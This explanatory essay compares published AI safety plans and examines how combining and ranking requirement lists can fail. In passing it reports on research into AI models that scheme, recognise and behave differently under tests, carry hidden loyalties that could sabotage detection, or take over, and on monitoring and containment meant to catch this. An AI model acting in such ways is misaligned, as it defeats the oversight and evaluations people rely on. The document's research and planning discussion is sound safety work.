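Even a small stock of chips could eventually let a secret project build superintelligence, and a rough calculation gives an estimate of when. The AI Futures Project supposes that without the deal superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, roughly a year after the deal begins. If progress were exactly proportional to compute, a project with a thirtieth of a leading company's compute would need about 30 years to make the same progress. The AI Futures Project's own model is more detailed and gives a much shorter time. A shorter time makes sense because progress depends on more than compute, and the secret project could copy methods that the open projects publish.

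The result is sensitive to how many chips the inspectors miss. Suppose, for simplicity, that the hidden project needs exactly ten years with 1.5% of the chips, and that its speed is proportional to its share:

| Chips that inspectors find | Chips that stay hidden | Time until the hidden project succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 98.5% | 1.5% | 10 years |
| 97% | 3% | 5 years |
| 95% | 5% | 3 years |

Finding only 97% of the chips would halve the time available. The scenario has about 11 years between the deal and the handover, so there is little room for error.

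This is hard to reconcile with another part of the plan. If researchers have not solved alignment by 2040, Plan A lets the pause continue for as long as they need, but a secret project would also continue. The open projects could move ahead just fast enough to stay in front of it, which Kokotajlo counts as an advantage over Plan S, in which nobody moves ahead at all. But they would then be building more capable AIs before anyone knew how to align them, which the pause was meant to prevent. Inspectors may find the secret project in the meantime, or become confident that none exists, and then the deadline would no longer apply.

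Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if a hidden project could do far more than estimated, that would be even worse news about the present race. If a government could reach superintelligence in two years with a tiny fraction of the world's chips, the leading companies could do it in a few months with what they have now. Doubting the estimate is therefore a reason to want a shorter or stricter deal, but not a reason to be comfortable with having no deal.

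### What the authors think of their chances

The authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it happening at 5 to 20%, according to a written summary of the interview by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does happen, an estimate the summary attributes only to him. He compares the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone, which has similar odds (one in six, or about 17%).

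The podcast's web page gives the same two figures, but it repeats the same summary, so it doesn't independently confirm them. The low odds of adoption fit what the authors have said elsewhere. When the plan came out, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the six authors, wrote in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes that it "isn't likely to happen". Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that a major deal with China and making companies go much slower were both unlikely, and that publishing all research was probably the least likely of all.

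Multiplying the two estimates gives a 4 to 17% chance that governments carry out something like Plan A and avoid total catastrophe. This excludes the chance that things go well without the plan, so it is not an estimate of humanity's overall chances. Kokotajlo nonetheless expects that people will not solve the problems in time.

If governments do adopt Plan A, the authors think the most likely failure is that a national regulator approves a dangerous AI because it believes the AI is safe. They worry about this most in the early years, before regulators and scientists have had time to learn. They think the next most likely failure is that the deal collapses, perhaps because of something unrelated to AI, such as a war over Taiwan.

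### Three lists that start from other assumptions

Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Mowshowitz quotes Hobbhahn's first reaction to Plan A, a common one, that "too many low probability things have to go right". Hobbhahn then decided that this mostly showed how hard the problem was, and that Plan A was the best plan available. He had published a shorter plan in January 2025 that gave governments far less to do. Sam Bowman of Anthropic had written a plan for AI companies a few months before that, and two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published one in May 2025 that gave governments more to do than Plan A does.

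#### Sam Bowman's checklist for a company

*The Checklist*, published in September 2024, sets out what Anthropic, or another developer in a similar position, would need to achieve for the arrival of broadly superhuman AI to go well. Bowman, who led a safety research group at Anthropic at the time, wrote it as a personal view but drew heavily on discussions with colleagues.

Bowman assumes that AI able to do any job a person can do remotely is possible, and that if so, companies will probably build it before 2030, while business and politics are much like today's. Such AI could speed up AI research and lead to much more capable systems within months or years. Bowman also assumes that alignment takes real effort and gets harder as systems become more powerful.

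The items fall into three periods. In the first, before human-level AI exists, the company has to stay close to the frontier, because Bowman thinks it can do little useful safety work without access to the most advanced models. It also has to largely solve alignment for the first human-level systems, protect its models from theft, and prepare for the possibility that AI systems have interests that deserve moral consideration. In the second, it uses those human-level systems to do much of the remaining safety research, and must be ready to pause development or withdraw a model if its safeguards are not good enough.

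Bowman lists no items for the third period, when AI is broadly superhuman. By then the company should already have made its most important decisions, and Bowman hopes more legitimate institutions will make the rest. The third period serves as the outcome, and Bowman works backward from it to what the company must finish before it begins.

Staying close to the frontier makes sense for a company that expects its rivals to keep going whatever it does. It would be pointless in Plan A, where governments control the pace, because the plan deliberately allows dozens of companies to catch up.

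#### Marius Hobbhahn's plan for three years

In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Hobbhahn asks what AI companies should do if they have very little time, assuming that by 2027 an AI could replace a top researcher at a leading company. Hobbhahn considered this plausible enough to plan for and worried that no company had published a detailed plan for it. (In July 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028.) Hobbhahn also advises planners to make conservative assumptions about safety research and not to count on a major breakthrough arriving first.

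Because time is so short, Hobbhahn sets a minimal goal. Companies must keep their most capable models secure from very well-resourced thieves. They must also be very sure that the first AI to do a large share of alignment research is not *scheming* (secretly pursuing its own aims while appearing to cooperate). If companies do both, that AI can help with the harder problems that come next.

Hobbhahn then sorts the work into two layers. The first contains what companies most need:

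- models whose written reasoning people can read and trust;
- much better monitoring;
- containment that works even if people can no longer read the reasoning;
- a deeper understanding of scheming;
- better tests of what models can do and tend to do;
- strong security.

The second layer includes better near-term alignment methods, continued research into how models work internally (interpretability), a safety-first culture, and more openness about how companies reason about safety. Interpretability is a favourite of many researchers and might matter a great deal over 20 years, but Hobbhahn puts it in the second layer because he does not want the plan to depend on it succeeding within three years.

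#### MIRI's agenda for an international halt

MIRI, a research nonprofit, has long argued that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably kill everyone. In its agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher aim to avoid human extinction and other catastrophes, including war between great powers and permanent authoritarian rule. They assume that AI will soon outperform human experts at every kind of mental work and that the present course is likely to end in catastrophe.

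Barnett and Scher describe four ways governments might respond, and list research questions for each. In one, governments regulate lightly, as they mostly did in 2025. In another, the US government runs a national project and tries to gain control of AI development worldwide. In a third, countries hold each other back with threats of sabotage. Barnett and Scher consider the risk of catastrophe unacceptable in all three.

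They favour a fourth response, in which countries build an *off switch*, their term for the technical, legal and institutional machinery to restrict dangerous AI development internationally. Countries would build it before they agreed to use it, and would later use it for a coordinated halt on frontier AI. The agenda is addressed mainly to the US national security community and AI governance researchers.

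The off switch in the document is a requirement, because no halt could work without one, but most of the individual entries are research questions. Researchers could start on many of these immediately, but officials could not carry them out as written.

#### Which assumptions change the list

| | **Time** | **Who acts** | **Main items** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plan A** | Superintelligence in about 2030 without a deal | US and Chinese governments | Chip control, published research, a slowdown of about a decade |
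| **Bowman** | Human-level AI probably before 2030 | Anthropic or a similar company | Staying near the frontier, aligning early systems, automating safety research |
| **Hobbhahn** | AI replaces top researchers by 2027 | Leading AI companies | Security, readable reasoning, monitoring, containment |
| **MIRI** | AI better than all experts soon | Governments, starting with US security officials | An off switch, then a halt |

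The four lists differ more on who can act and whether AI can help than on timing. Bowman and Hobbhahn plan for companies that keep moving at close to their present pace, so their items have to be doable in the time that pace leaves. The AI Futures Project and MIRI think governments could change the pace.

Plan A, Bowman and Hobbhahn all rely on AIs of about human ability to do much of the alignment research. In remarks quoted by Mowshowitz, Nate Soares of MIRI calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future anyone has spelled out, but thinks that people working with AIs on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. Someone who believes this would expect the long period of research in the middle of Plan A to accomplish very little, and would want governments to use their power over chips to stop AI development.

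Another such assumption is that the deal will be stable. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed that governments dismantle the factories and machines that make advanced chips. If the deal then collapsed, countries would need perhaps 10 to 20 years to rebuild them and train leading AIs again, so the collapse would be far less dangerous. The team replied that this was plausibly at least as good as Plan A. Its main worry was that a secret project with 100,000 chips, which would give a country little advantage under Plan A, might get ahead if everyone else had stopped.

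Plan A and MIRI's agenda still share their most immediate work. Whether a government wants to slow AI down or halt it, it needs to know where the chips are and whether anyone is using them for training. Soares sees some hope in starting with Plan A, because it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to a full shutdown, and the inspectors would already be in place.

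## What it means to call an item necessary

Plan A, the halt that MIRI favours, and Bowman's checklist are all meant to prevent a catastrophe, but only the first two depend on knowing where the world's AI chips are. A company could follow Bowman's checklist without knowing this. People who call something necessary for AI safety often leave out which goal and which plan they mean.

An item is *necessary* for a goal if nobody can reach the goal without it, *sufficient* if it guarantees the goal by itself, and *helpful* if it makes the goal more likely. In terms of probability, for an item X and a goal G:

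| | **Condition** |
|---|---|
| **X is necessary** | P(G without X) = 0 |
| **X is sufficient** | P(G with X) = 1 |
| **X is helpful** | P(G with X) is greater than P(G without X) |

These probabilities depend on how hard the problem is and on what everyone else does. If the assumptions about either change, a necessary item can become merely helpful or pointless.

A necessary item can be useless by itself. If a plan needs both a treaty and verification, the treaty doesn't help until someone works out how to verify it. People can also call the treaty necessary without expecting it to happen. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes Plan A as a wish list, not a prediction.

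### "Necessary but not sufficient" in the Singapore Consensus

In the 2025 Singapore Consensus, Song and colleagues write that technical solutions for general-purpose AI are necessary but not sufficient for the overall safety of AI. The "not sufficient" part is easy to defend, because a company can ignore a safeguard that works. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers had predicted some prominent incidents of the previous year and had known for years how to mitigate them, but market incentives did not lead companies to do so. It calls technical solutions alone "far from sufficient" and does not say that scientific progress is the main bottleneck.

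Whether technical solutions are necessary depends on the goal. If the goal is only to avoid a catastrophe, governments could in principle halt the development of advanced AI without anyone learning how to make it safe. They would still need some technical work, such as ways to detect secret training runs. But Song and colleagues also want people to "embrace AI with confidence" and innovators to have as much room as possible. A halt would defeat these goals, so anyone who shares them needs technical solutions.

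Their claim is also about a whole category of work. The world may need some technical solutions without needing any particular one, if another would do the same job, so a reader cannot conclude that watermarking, say, is indispensable. The document follows a *defence-in-depth* model, in which several layers of protection back each other up, which suggests that many items are not indispensable.

The scope section of the 2026 edition drops the sentence calling technical solutions necessary. This may just be editing, since Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues use the word elsewhere. They call strategies for responding to incidents "a necessary and important step", particularly when prevention is difficult. Strictly speaking, necessity has no degrees, so a step cannot be particularly necessary. The sentence makes more sense as a claim about assumptions, namely that more depends on the response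 if prevention can achieve less.

### Greenblatt's Plans A to E

Ryan Greenblatt, who later co-wrote *AI 2040*, describes five plans in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), including a Plan E that the title leaves out. The assumptions change step by step, with the plans ordered by how much *political will* they need. Political will here means how much governments and companies are willing to give up for safety. With less political will, there is less time for safety work before someone builds dangerous AI.

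| **Plan** | **Who is willing to act** | **Time for safety work** | **What they do** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Many countries, in strong cooperation | 10 years | Invest heavily in safety and keep AI progress slow and controlled |
| **B** | The US government | 1 to 3 years | Secure a lead and use it for focused safety work |
| **C** | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | Spend its lead on misalignment, then hand over to AIs quickly and perhaps in a "janky" way |
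| **D** | A small team inside a company | Very little | Use limited compute to get research out of the AIs and prepare a plausibly safe handover |
| **E** | Almost nobody | Almost none | Try to increase political will |

Plan A requires international cooperation. Plan C does not include it, but is more dangerous. Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, rising to 75% under Plan E. (The 7% is not directly comparable with Kokotajlo's 15%, which is for total catastrophe.) So if these five plans are the only options, international cooperation is necessary for keeping the risk to 7% or less, but someone who would accept a much higher risk can regard it as very helpful rather than necessary.

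Even so, Greenblatt concludes that people should mainly work on improving Plans C and D, and emphasises the staff and leaders of AI companies. This is consistent with thinking that Plan A is much safer, because extra work on a plan is worth most when the world is fairly likely to follow that plan and the work would make a large difference to how it goes. A step can therefore be necessary to the safest plan and still be a poor use of one person's time.

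Greenblatt and Larsen have since worked out Plan C in more detail, in a supplement to *AI 2040* that they label a very rough draft. According to an online summary, *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, they assume a responsible company with a lead of one to 12 months. By default, the company should pause once its AIs are capable enough to take over AI research and safety work, and spend most of its lead making those AIs trustworthy. In Plan D, the company's leaders will not agree to a pause, so the plan cannot include one. The safety team may have to wait for more capable models before it can finish even the basic research.

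More time also makes new options possible, such as whole brain emulation (running a human mind as software), which would let people think as fast as AIs and not have to trust them. The roadmap estimates, with very low confidence, that this would take three to five years of enormous effort after fairly powerful AIs exist. The summary quotes a description of it as "very hard in Plan B and almost hopeless in Plan C".

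A plan can fail even if every step is completed. Greenblatt and Larsen write that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome of Plan C. They recommend the plan as the best use of limited resources, so its steps are requirements for a reasonable attempt, not for a good result.

### Three plans and seven items

An invented example shows what can happen when people with different plans combine their lists. Suppose there are three plans, each with three requirements:

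| **Item** | **Plan 1** | **Plan 2** | **Plan 3** |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | yes | | |
| Treaty | yes | | |
| Human-led alignment research | yes | | |
| Security | | yes | yes |
| Automated alignment research | | yes | |
| Evaluations | | yes | yes |
| Societal resilience | | | yes |

A group could publish the *union*, the seven items that appear in at least one plan. It could publish the *intersection*, the items that appear in every plan, but there are none. Or it could take a majority vote on each item, with one vote per plan. Security and evaluations would then pass two to one, and the other five items would fail by the same margin.

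The majority list doesn't complete any of the plans, though it looks like a sensible compromise. Plan 2 still lacks automated alignment research, Plan 3 still lacks societal resilience, and nobody has started on Plan 1.

Now suppose that exactly one of the plans would work, and that nobody knows which. Plan 1 has a 0.4 chance of being the right one, Plan 2 also has 0.4, and Plan 3 has 0.2. The right plan succeeds only if people carry out all three of its items. The chance of success is then the sum of the chances of the plans that they complete:

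| **Items carried out** | **Plans completed** | **Chance of success** |
|---|---|---|
| Security and evaluations | None | 0 |
| Security, evaluations and the treaty | None | 0 |
| Security, evaluations and societal resilience | Plan 3 | 0.2 |
| Security, evaluations and automated alignment research | Plan 2 | 0.4 |
| Security, evaluations, automated alignment research and societal resilience | Plans 2 and 3 | 0.6 |

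Instead of counting one vote per plan, the group could score each item by adding up the chances of the plans that need it. Security and evaluations would each score 0.6, societal resilience 0.2, and the other four items 0.4. The same two items score highest, and they still achieve nothing on their own. The treaty scores twice as high as societal resilience, but for a group that already has security and evaluations, adding the treaty is worth nothing, while adding societal resilience is worth 0.2.

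The damage depends on how many items the group can fund. A group that can fund four has an average chance of 0.2 if it goes down the ranking and breaks ties at random, compared with 0.6 if it funds the best four. If it can fund six or seven, the ranking does as well as any other method. A long list that someone will fund in full therefore needs no ranking, and a ranking is most misleading when money is short, which is when people most want one.

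### Why average scores go wrong

Surveys often have experts score each item separately, then average the scores. Suppose four experts favor Plan 1, four favor Plan 2 and two favor Plan 3, and each gives ten points to every item in their own plan and zero to the rest. Security and evaluations would average six points, societal resilience two, and the other items four. These averages show how many experts wanted each item, but not which items they wanted together.

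This matters because the items are *complements*, meaning they are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Automated alignment research adds 0.4 for a group that already has security and evaluations, but nothing for a group that has verification and human-led research. The reverse is true of the treaty. No fixed pair of scores can therefore rank the two items correctly for both groups, however well the experts understand each item.

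The example is extreme because carrying out two-thirds of a plan gives no chance of success. Suppose instead that each item of the right plan contributes a third of the chance of success, whether or not anyone carries out the other two. Security and evaluations would then give a 0.4 chance together. Adding either the treaty or automated research would raise it by about 0.13, and adding societal resilience by about 0.07. Ranking the items by score would work perfectly, although the plans and their chances are the same as before. The scores do not show how far the items depend on one another, so a reader needs to know that before trusting a ranked list.

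### The discursive dilemma

Philosophers and legal scholars have studied a similar problem in courts and committees. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) discuss a case from the legal literature in which three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is legally liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

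| | **Valid contract?** | **Breach?** | **Liable?** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge 1** | yes | no | no |
| **Judge 2** | no | yes | no |
| **Judge 3** | yes | yes | yes |
| **Majority** | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority is not, because it accepts both conditions for liability and then rejects liability. List and Pettit call this the *discursive dilemma*. A group that settles every question by majority vote risks contradicting itself, and to stay consistent it must sometimes overrule the majority.

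They then prove that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. Take a group of at least two people who judge at least two separate propositions, together with the claim that both are true and the denial of that claim. The theorem requires the group's judgments to be rational in the following sense. For every proposition, the group accepts either it or its negation, never both, and it also accepts whatever follows logically from the rest. No procedure can always produce such judgments and also meet three conditions:

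- **Universal domain:** it works for every possible combination of views, as long as each member's own views are rational.
- **Anonymity:** it does not matter which member holds which view.
- **Systematicity:** the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and does so in the same way for every proposition.

In the three-plan example, a majority also supports each item on a list that no member would choose. But security and evaluations do not contradict each other, so the majority list is useless but consistent. The group's judgments become inconsistent if it also votes on the statement "our list completes at least one plan". All three planners would vote yes, because each is thinking of their own list. The group would then accept both the statement and a list that makes it false, which is a discursive dilemma.

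The example differs from the theorem in two other ways. List and Pettit deal only with yes-or-no judgments and explicitly set aside degrees of confidence and preference rankings, so their proof does not cover the chances of 0.4 and 0.2 or the averages of experts' scores. Their proof also rules out every procedure that meets their conditions, while the example only shows a few procedures failing in one case.

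One of the theorem's exceptions helps explain why the planners do so badly. Majority voting gives consistent judgments for an odd number of people if they can stand in a line so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. The judgments are consistent because they match those of the person in the middle. If planners could line up like this, a majority vote would return that person's complete plan. The three planners cannot, because each wants an item that neither of the others wants, so whoever stands in the middle will have an opponent on each side for that item.

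List and Pettit also discuss requiring unanimity before the group accepts anything. This avoids contradictions but leaves many questions open. In the three-plan example, the planners would not agree to include any item.

### Karnofsky's objection: a playbook instead of a plan

All of this assumes that success depends on completing a plan, which Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, doubts. In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023), he argues that a plan is for situations where people will almost certainly fail unless they achieve several things that would not otherwise happen. Starting a company is one example, since nobody starts one by doing nothing. He thinks AI risk is different, and prefers a *playbook*, a set of measures each of which might help.

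The playbook has four kinds of measure: alignment research, standards and monitoring, a successful AI company that is careful, and information security. Karnofsky favours measures where a little success helps a little and a lot helps a lot, even if people badly neglect the others. A modest improvement in security, for example, might mean that stealing a dangerous model takes months longer. At the other extreme, a cheap alignment method that worked even on AIs far beyond human ability could put the world in a very good position without much progress elsewhere. Since no measure has to wait for another, Karnofsky thinks most people can reasonably choose between them by personal fit. (Karnofsky discloses that his wife is the president of Anthropic, which bears on the measure about a careful company.)

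The argument relies on two beliefs, one of which is about the default outcome. Karnofsky thinks there is a nontrivial chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety stops growing and makes no surprising discoveries. Aligning the first AIs of roughly human ability might be easy, although it might also be "fiendishly hard". If the world might be fine anyway, no additional measure is strictly necessary.

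The other belief is that the measures work largely independently. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50% by default and each of the four measures removes a fifth of the remaining risk. One measure would reduce the risk to 40%, and all four would reduce it to about 20%. The order would not matter, and if one were left out, each of the others would still remove a fifth of the remaining risk.

Optimism about the default outcome is not enough without this independence. In the three-plan example, suppose there is a 0.3 chance that things go well whatever anyone does, and that otherwise the chances are as before. Security and evaluations alone now give a 0.3 chance of success, the same as doing nothing. Adding the treaty doesn't change this, but adding automated research instead raises the chance to 0.58. So even people who think things may go well by default have reason to ask which measures belong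 together.

A pessimist about AI safety need not favour a list of fixed requirements. One position described in the online post *senses of alignment by default* is that AI will not be safe by default, but that some feasible combination of research, policy and concern among company staff can avoid a catastrophe. Someone who holds this position thinks people must act, but may also think several different combinations would work.

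Some items in the playbook also seem to depend on others. In a footnote, Karnofsky quotes an argument that regulation mostly provides time to find a better solution, such as alignment, unless it can block an explosion in AI capabilities altogether. If the compute effectively available for AI grows fourfold every year, someone who evades the rules with a sixteenth of the resources can create the same danger within two years. The delay might be only 3, 6 or 12 months, which is worth little unless people use it to solve alignment. Alignment depends less on regulation, since an alignment method that takes few resources would be useful with or without a delay.

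#### What a defender of requirement lists replies

ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence, criticises Karnofsky's approach by name. Its main complaint is that the approach puts power in the hands of a few trusted people, but it also argues against partial plans in general. *Designing the DIP*, about the group's own Direct Institutional Plan, says that a plan is effective only if carrying it out successfully would solve the whole problem. Partial plans tend to leave the hardest step to someone else, and if every plan does this, nobody takes that step.

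ControlAI writes that "detection without enforcement is insufficient." Its example is the testing of AI models for dangerous behaviour by organisations such as METR. The testers improve their methods, find something alarming and report it to a company or a government, and the plan ends there. Nothing prevents the company from ignoring the report and carrying on.

That sentence is true, but it does not show that detection is worthless without enforcement. Karnofsky argues that even a vague, voluntary standard could change how companies behave. A company that released a model it could not show to be safe might face bad press and unhappy employees, and governments might later copy the standard into law. If so, evaluations help a little without enforcement and much more with it. If companies in a race would ignore everything short of a legal ban, ControlAI is right that evaluations alone achieve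 almost nothing.

ControlAI's test is also easier to pass than it sounds, because a plan can pass based on what it would achieve "if people carry it out successfully", however unlikely that is. In ControlAI's own plan, countries around the world ban the development of superintelligence, and an international agreement enforces the bans. That would address the whole problem, but it may be very unlikely to happen. Someone who expects the plan to fail might do more good with a modest measure that works in other circumstances too.

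The defenders' stronger argument is that someone has to check whether everyone's work is sufficient when combined. If everyone chooses from a playbook by personal fit, many people may end up working on evaluations while nobody is responsible for acting on the results. A requirement list shows that gap, even to a reader who doubts that every item is strictly necessary.

Requirement lists can also allow for failure. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, recommends in *what makes a good ai safety plan* that plans have backups in case a major component fails or an assumption turns out to be wrong. In the three-plan example, a group that has completed Plan 2 can also complete Plan 3 by adding societal resilience, the item with the lowest score, which raises its chance of success from 0.4 to 0.6. Using Plan 1 as the backup instead would raise that chance to 0.8, but it would take three more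 items, and completing only one or two of them would not raise the chance at all.

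## Coverage: which topics each kind of list includes and leaves out

A group can complete a plan only if someone has noticed every step. The main argument for drafting lists jointly is that a group from more fields and countries will overlook less.

Published lists have gaps. Peter Slattery and colleagues run the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks from published frameworks, sorted into categories. For the first version, released in August 2024, they compared 43 frameworks using 23 detailed categories. The average framework mentioned 34% of the categories, or about eight, and the broadest mentioned 70%. The team has since added more frameworks and a category for risks from interactions between AI systems, so the average may have changed.

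In principle, pooling lists closes such gaps quickly. If each person has an independent 34% chance of thinking of any given topic, two people would both miss it with probability 0.66 × 0.66, or about 0.44, so their pooled list would cover about 56% of the topics on average. Five people would cover 87%, and ten would cover 98%.

Unlike these imaginary drafters, real ones have often read the same papers, so ten of them may think of little more than one would. They also leave out some of the topics they think of, partly because of scope rules. The repository's averages can't show how much either problem matters, because they combine large groups with single authors and include frameworks that score low because they deliberately cover only one kind of harm. Comparing particular documents topic by topic is a better test.

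### Nine topics in six documents

Three of the six documents compared here are joint documents: the 2024 survey by Anwar and colleagues, the 2026 Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues, and the 2026 Singapore Consensus. The other three are *The Checklist*, by Sam Bowman; Plan A, by the AI Futures Project; and *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence*, which the research organisation Forethought published in March 2026. The Forethought document describes eight projects that someone could set up, roughly in order of how excited Forethought's staff are about them.

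In the table, "absent" means that no heading or listed item is about the topic, though a long document may still refer to it briefly. "Mentioned" means that the document includes the topic in another item, or reports evidence on it without calling for action. Brackets show the owner if the document names one.

| | Anwar and colleagues | 2026 Safety Report | Singapore Consensus | Bowman | Plan A | Forethought |
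|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Evaluations that work when models recognise tests** | Absent | Mentioned | Priority | Requirement (Anthropic) | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| **Security of model weights against states** | Absent | Absent | Absent | Requirement (Anthropic) | Requirement (data centres under inspection) | Absent |
| **Verification of limits between rivals** | Absent | Absent | Priority | Absent | Requirement (US and China) | Priority |
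| **Slowing development** | Mentioned | Absent | Absent | Requirement (Anthropic) | Requirement (US and China) | Absent |
| **Concentration of power** | Mentioned | Absent | Absent | Mentioned | Requirement (US and China) | Priority (a new organisation) |
| **Societal resilience** | Absent | Mentioned | Priority | Requirement (governments, with Anthropic's help) | Mentioned | Priority |
| **Handing alignment research to AI** | Absent | Absent | Mentioned | Requirement (Anthropic) | Requirement (participating countries) | Mentioned |
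| **AI character** | Priority | Absent | Mentioned | Absent | Mentioned | Priority (a new organisation) |
| **Welfare of AI systems** | Absent | Absent | Absent | Requirement (Anthropic) | Mentioned | Mentioned |

Lists marked as covering the same topic sometimes differ in what they mean by it. Bowman's entry on slowing development is about one company preparing to pause its own work, so that it could recover from cancelling a major release. Plan A has every leading company slow down at once. *AI character* is Forethought's term for the traits a developer wants a model to have, such as honesty and a sense of when to refuse. On the same topic, Anwar and colleagues ask whose values developers should build into a model and how they should handle conflicts between values. The Singapore drafters cover only part of it, mainly models that flatter users and reinforce harmful beliefs.

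The same topic sometimes appears as a solution in one document and a danger in another. Bowman's checklist and Plan A both depend on AI systems doing much of the alignment research. The Singapore Consensus notes that developers already use AI to automate large parts of their safety work, and calls for ways to check that those systems are trustworthy. Anyone following Bowman's checklist would need those checks too.

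Plan A covers all nine topics in some form, and Bowman's checklist and Forethought's list cover seven each. The Singapore Consensus covers five, the survey three and the Safety Report two. If joint drafting generally broadened coverage, we would expect roughly the reverse order.

The result depends heavily on the choice of rows, however. Most of these nine topics are steps in somebody's plan for dealing with very powerful AI, which favours the authors who wrote such plans. Five other topics give the opposite result:

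- sexual images that people make with AI without the subject's consent;
- harm to users' mental health;
- screening of commercial DNA orders;
- *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads;
- failures that arise when several agents interact.

The Singapore drafters ask for work on all five. None of these topics has its own entry in the three small-team lists, although Forethought wants better evidence on how a chatbot should talk someone out of psychosis. A joint document can therefore cover more present harms and technical problems but leave out more of the steps towards a safe outcome.

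Bowman and Plan A also consulted many other people. Small teams can get some of the benefit of many reviewers without letting the reviewers decide what stays on the list.

### What scope rules remove

The 2026 Safety Report is the clearest case of a large group covering fewer topics. After what Bengio calls extensive consultation, the report narrowed its scope to *emerging risks*, which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It dropped bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. The number of contributing experts rose slightly between the two editions, so a shortage of people who knew about these topics does not explain their removal.

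Bengio and colleagues did this because they wanted their report to complement broader assessments, including the work of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. If the panel covers privacy well, people who read both reports will still learn about it. But a topic could be missed if each group assumes, without checking, that another will cover it.

Concentration of power may be in this position. The 2025 edition of the report had a section on market concentration, but the 2026 edition has no section on concentration of any kind. Yet in a foreword to the 2026 edition, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw lists concentration of power among the challenges the report reviews, alongside labour markets and human autonomy, which do have sections. A government official who relied on the foreword would think the report covers the subject more fully than it does.

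Anwar and colleagues preferred challenges that were not speculative, which can make a list slow to include new problems. One of their 18 challenges covers misleading evaluations, with subheadings on test questions that leak into training data, small wording changes that alter a model's score, and biased graders. No subheading covers models that behave differently when they recognise a test.

In his checklist, published in the same month as the journal version of the survey, Bowman expected models to become capable of recognising tests, and wanted developers to prepare evidence that their evaluations would still work. By 2026 there was evidence of this problem. Bengio and colleagues reported that models more often distinguish tests from real use, which means dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. The Singapore drafters cite a case in which Apollo Research tested a Claude model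 and found it so aware of being evaluated that the results could not provide reliable evidence of its alignment. Their three critical priorities include developing evaluations that remain reliable when models recognise them.

One success does not show that speculative items are generally worth including. Many predictions about AI turn out wrong, and a survey full of them would have been less useful to new researchers looking for a problem to work on. But the example does show that waiting until few people dispute a problem, as the rule requires, leaves a drafter less time to prepare for it.

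The Singapore Consensus excludes AI policy research, so topics related to policy appear in it only as engineering problems. It leaves out treaties but includes chips that can prove what computations they have run. It also lists secure infrastructure for telling outside authorities when a company internally uses a model that crosses a regulatory threshold. A regulator would have to set the threshold and act on the information, and both tasks are outside the document's scope.

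Small teams also limit the scope of their lists. Bowman says the checklist is disproportionately about technical research and catastrophic risks, which follows from Bowman's job. It probably leaves out verification between rivals because it is written for a company, which can't negotiate or inspect an arms control agreement. A reader raised the topic in the comments, suggesting that companies use large amounts of AI labour to improve the tracking of data centres and make international agreements cheaper to check.

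### Forethought's list of neglected projects

Forethought selects its items in almost the opposite way to the joint drafters. It looks for good, neglected and fairly concrete projects that readers "might not have thought much about before", so a widely accepted project is less likely to qualify. For example, the list omits security against theft by governments, but Forethought may consider it very important and assume that readers have heard of it.

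The eight projects, in order, are:

1. an independent organisation to evaluate AI character;
2. automated *macrostrategy*, in which AI systems do research on large strategic and philosophical questions;
3. an organisation to check AI systems for sabotage and hidden loyalties;
4. an organisation to make deals with AI systems that may be misaligned;
5. AI tools that help the public reason and judge claims;
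6. AI tools for coordination, including verification;
7. an institute for the governance of space;
8. a coalition of machine learning researchers who agree to act together if companies cross certain lines.

Most of these would need a new organisation, so the owner Forethought describes often doesn't exist yet. The evaluator of AI character would check whether models in realistic conditions, such as long conversations, behave as their developers say they should. It would publish the results and press developers to improve their specifications. A developer could run the tests itself, but it would have an interest in passing them.

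The fourth project is a new organisation that would make deals with misaligned AI systems. An early system might be secretly misaligned but not yet capable enough to take over, and if nobody notices, a later system might succeed. Forethought suggests offering the early system something it wants in return for revealing its aims and helping with alignment. To give the system some reason to believe the offer, the organisation would never lie to AIs, would honour small deals in public, and could hold money in escrow. It might also work out how to make such promises legally binding.

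This project overlaps with concern for AI welfare, because it gives AI systems something they want and a way to report mistreatment or wrongdoing. But Forethought argues for the deals on grounds of human safety, while Bowman treats welfare as a reason in itself. Bowman wants a company to start with a small programme on AI systems' possible interests, because a company that waits until most people find the question urgent is unlikely to arrive at a coherent policy.

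Bowman and the AI Futures Project hope AI systems will solve alignment. With automated macrostrategy, Forethought hopes they will also design institutions and identify new risks. It thinks getting this ability even three to six months earlier could matter a lot. Without a deliberate effort, models may be slower to become good at philosophy and strategy, because trainers have few correct answers to score them against. Forethought proposes collecting examples and ratings from people with good judgement, and being ready to spend well over $100 million on running the models.

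The third and eighth projects are the main responses to concentration of power. Forethought wants to test whether a model that someone has secretly trained to be loyal to them could sabotage the tests meant to detect this loyalty. The coalition's leverage would come from the difficulty companies have in replacing their researchers. Members could refuse to work on a government project, for example, unless its models refused to help with blatant seizures of power. They would lose much of this leverage once AI could do their jobs, so the coalition would need to act before then.

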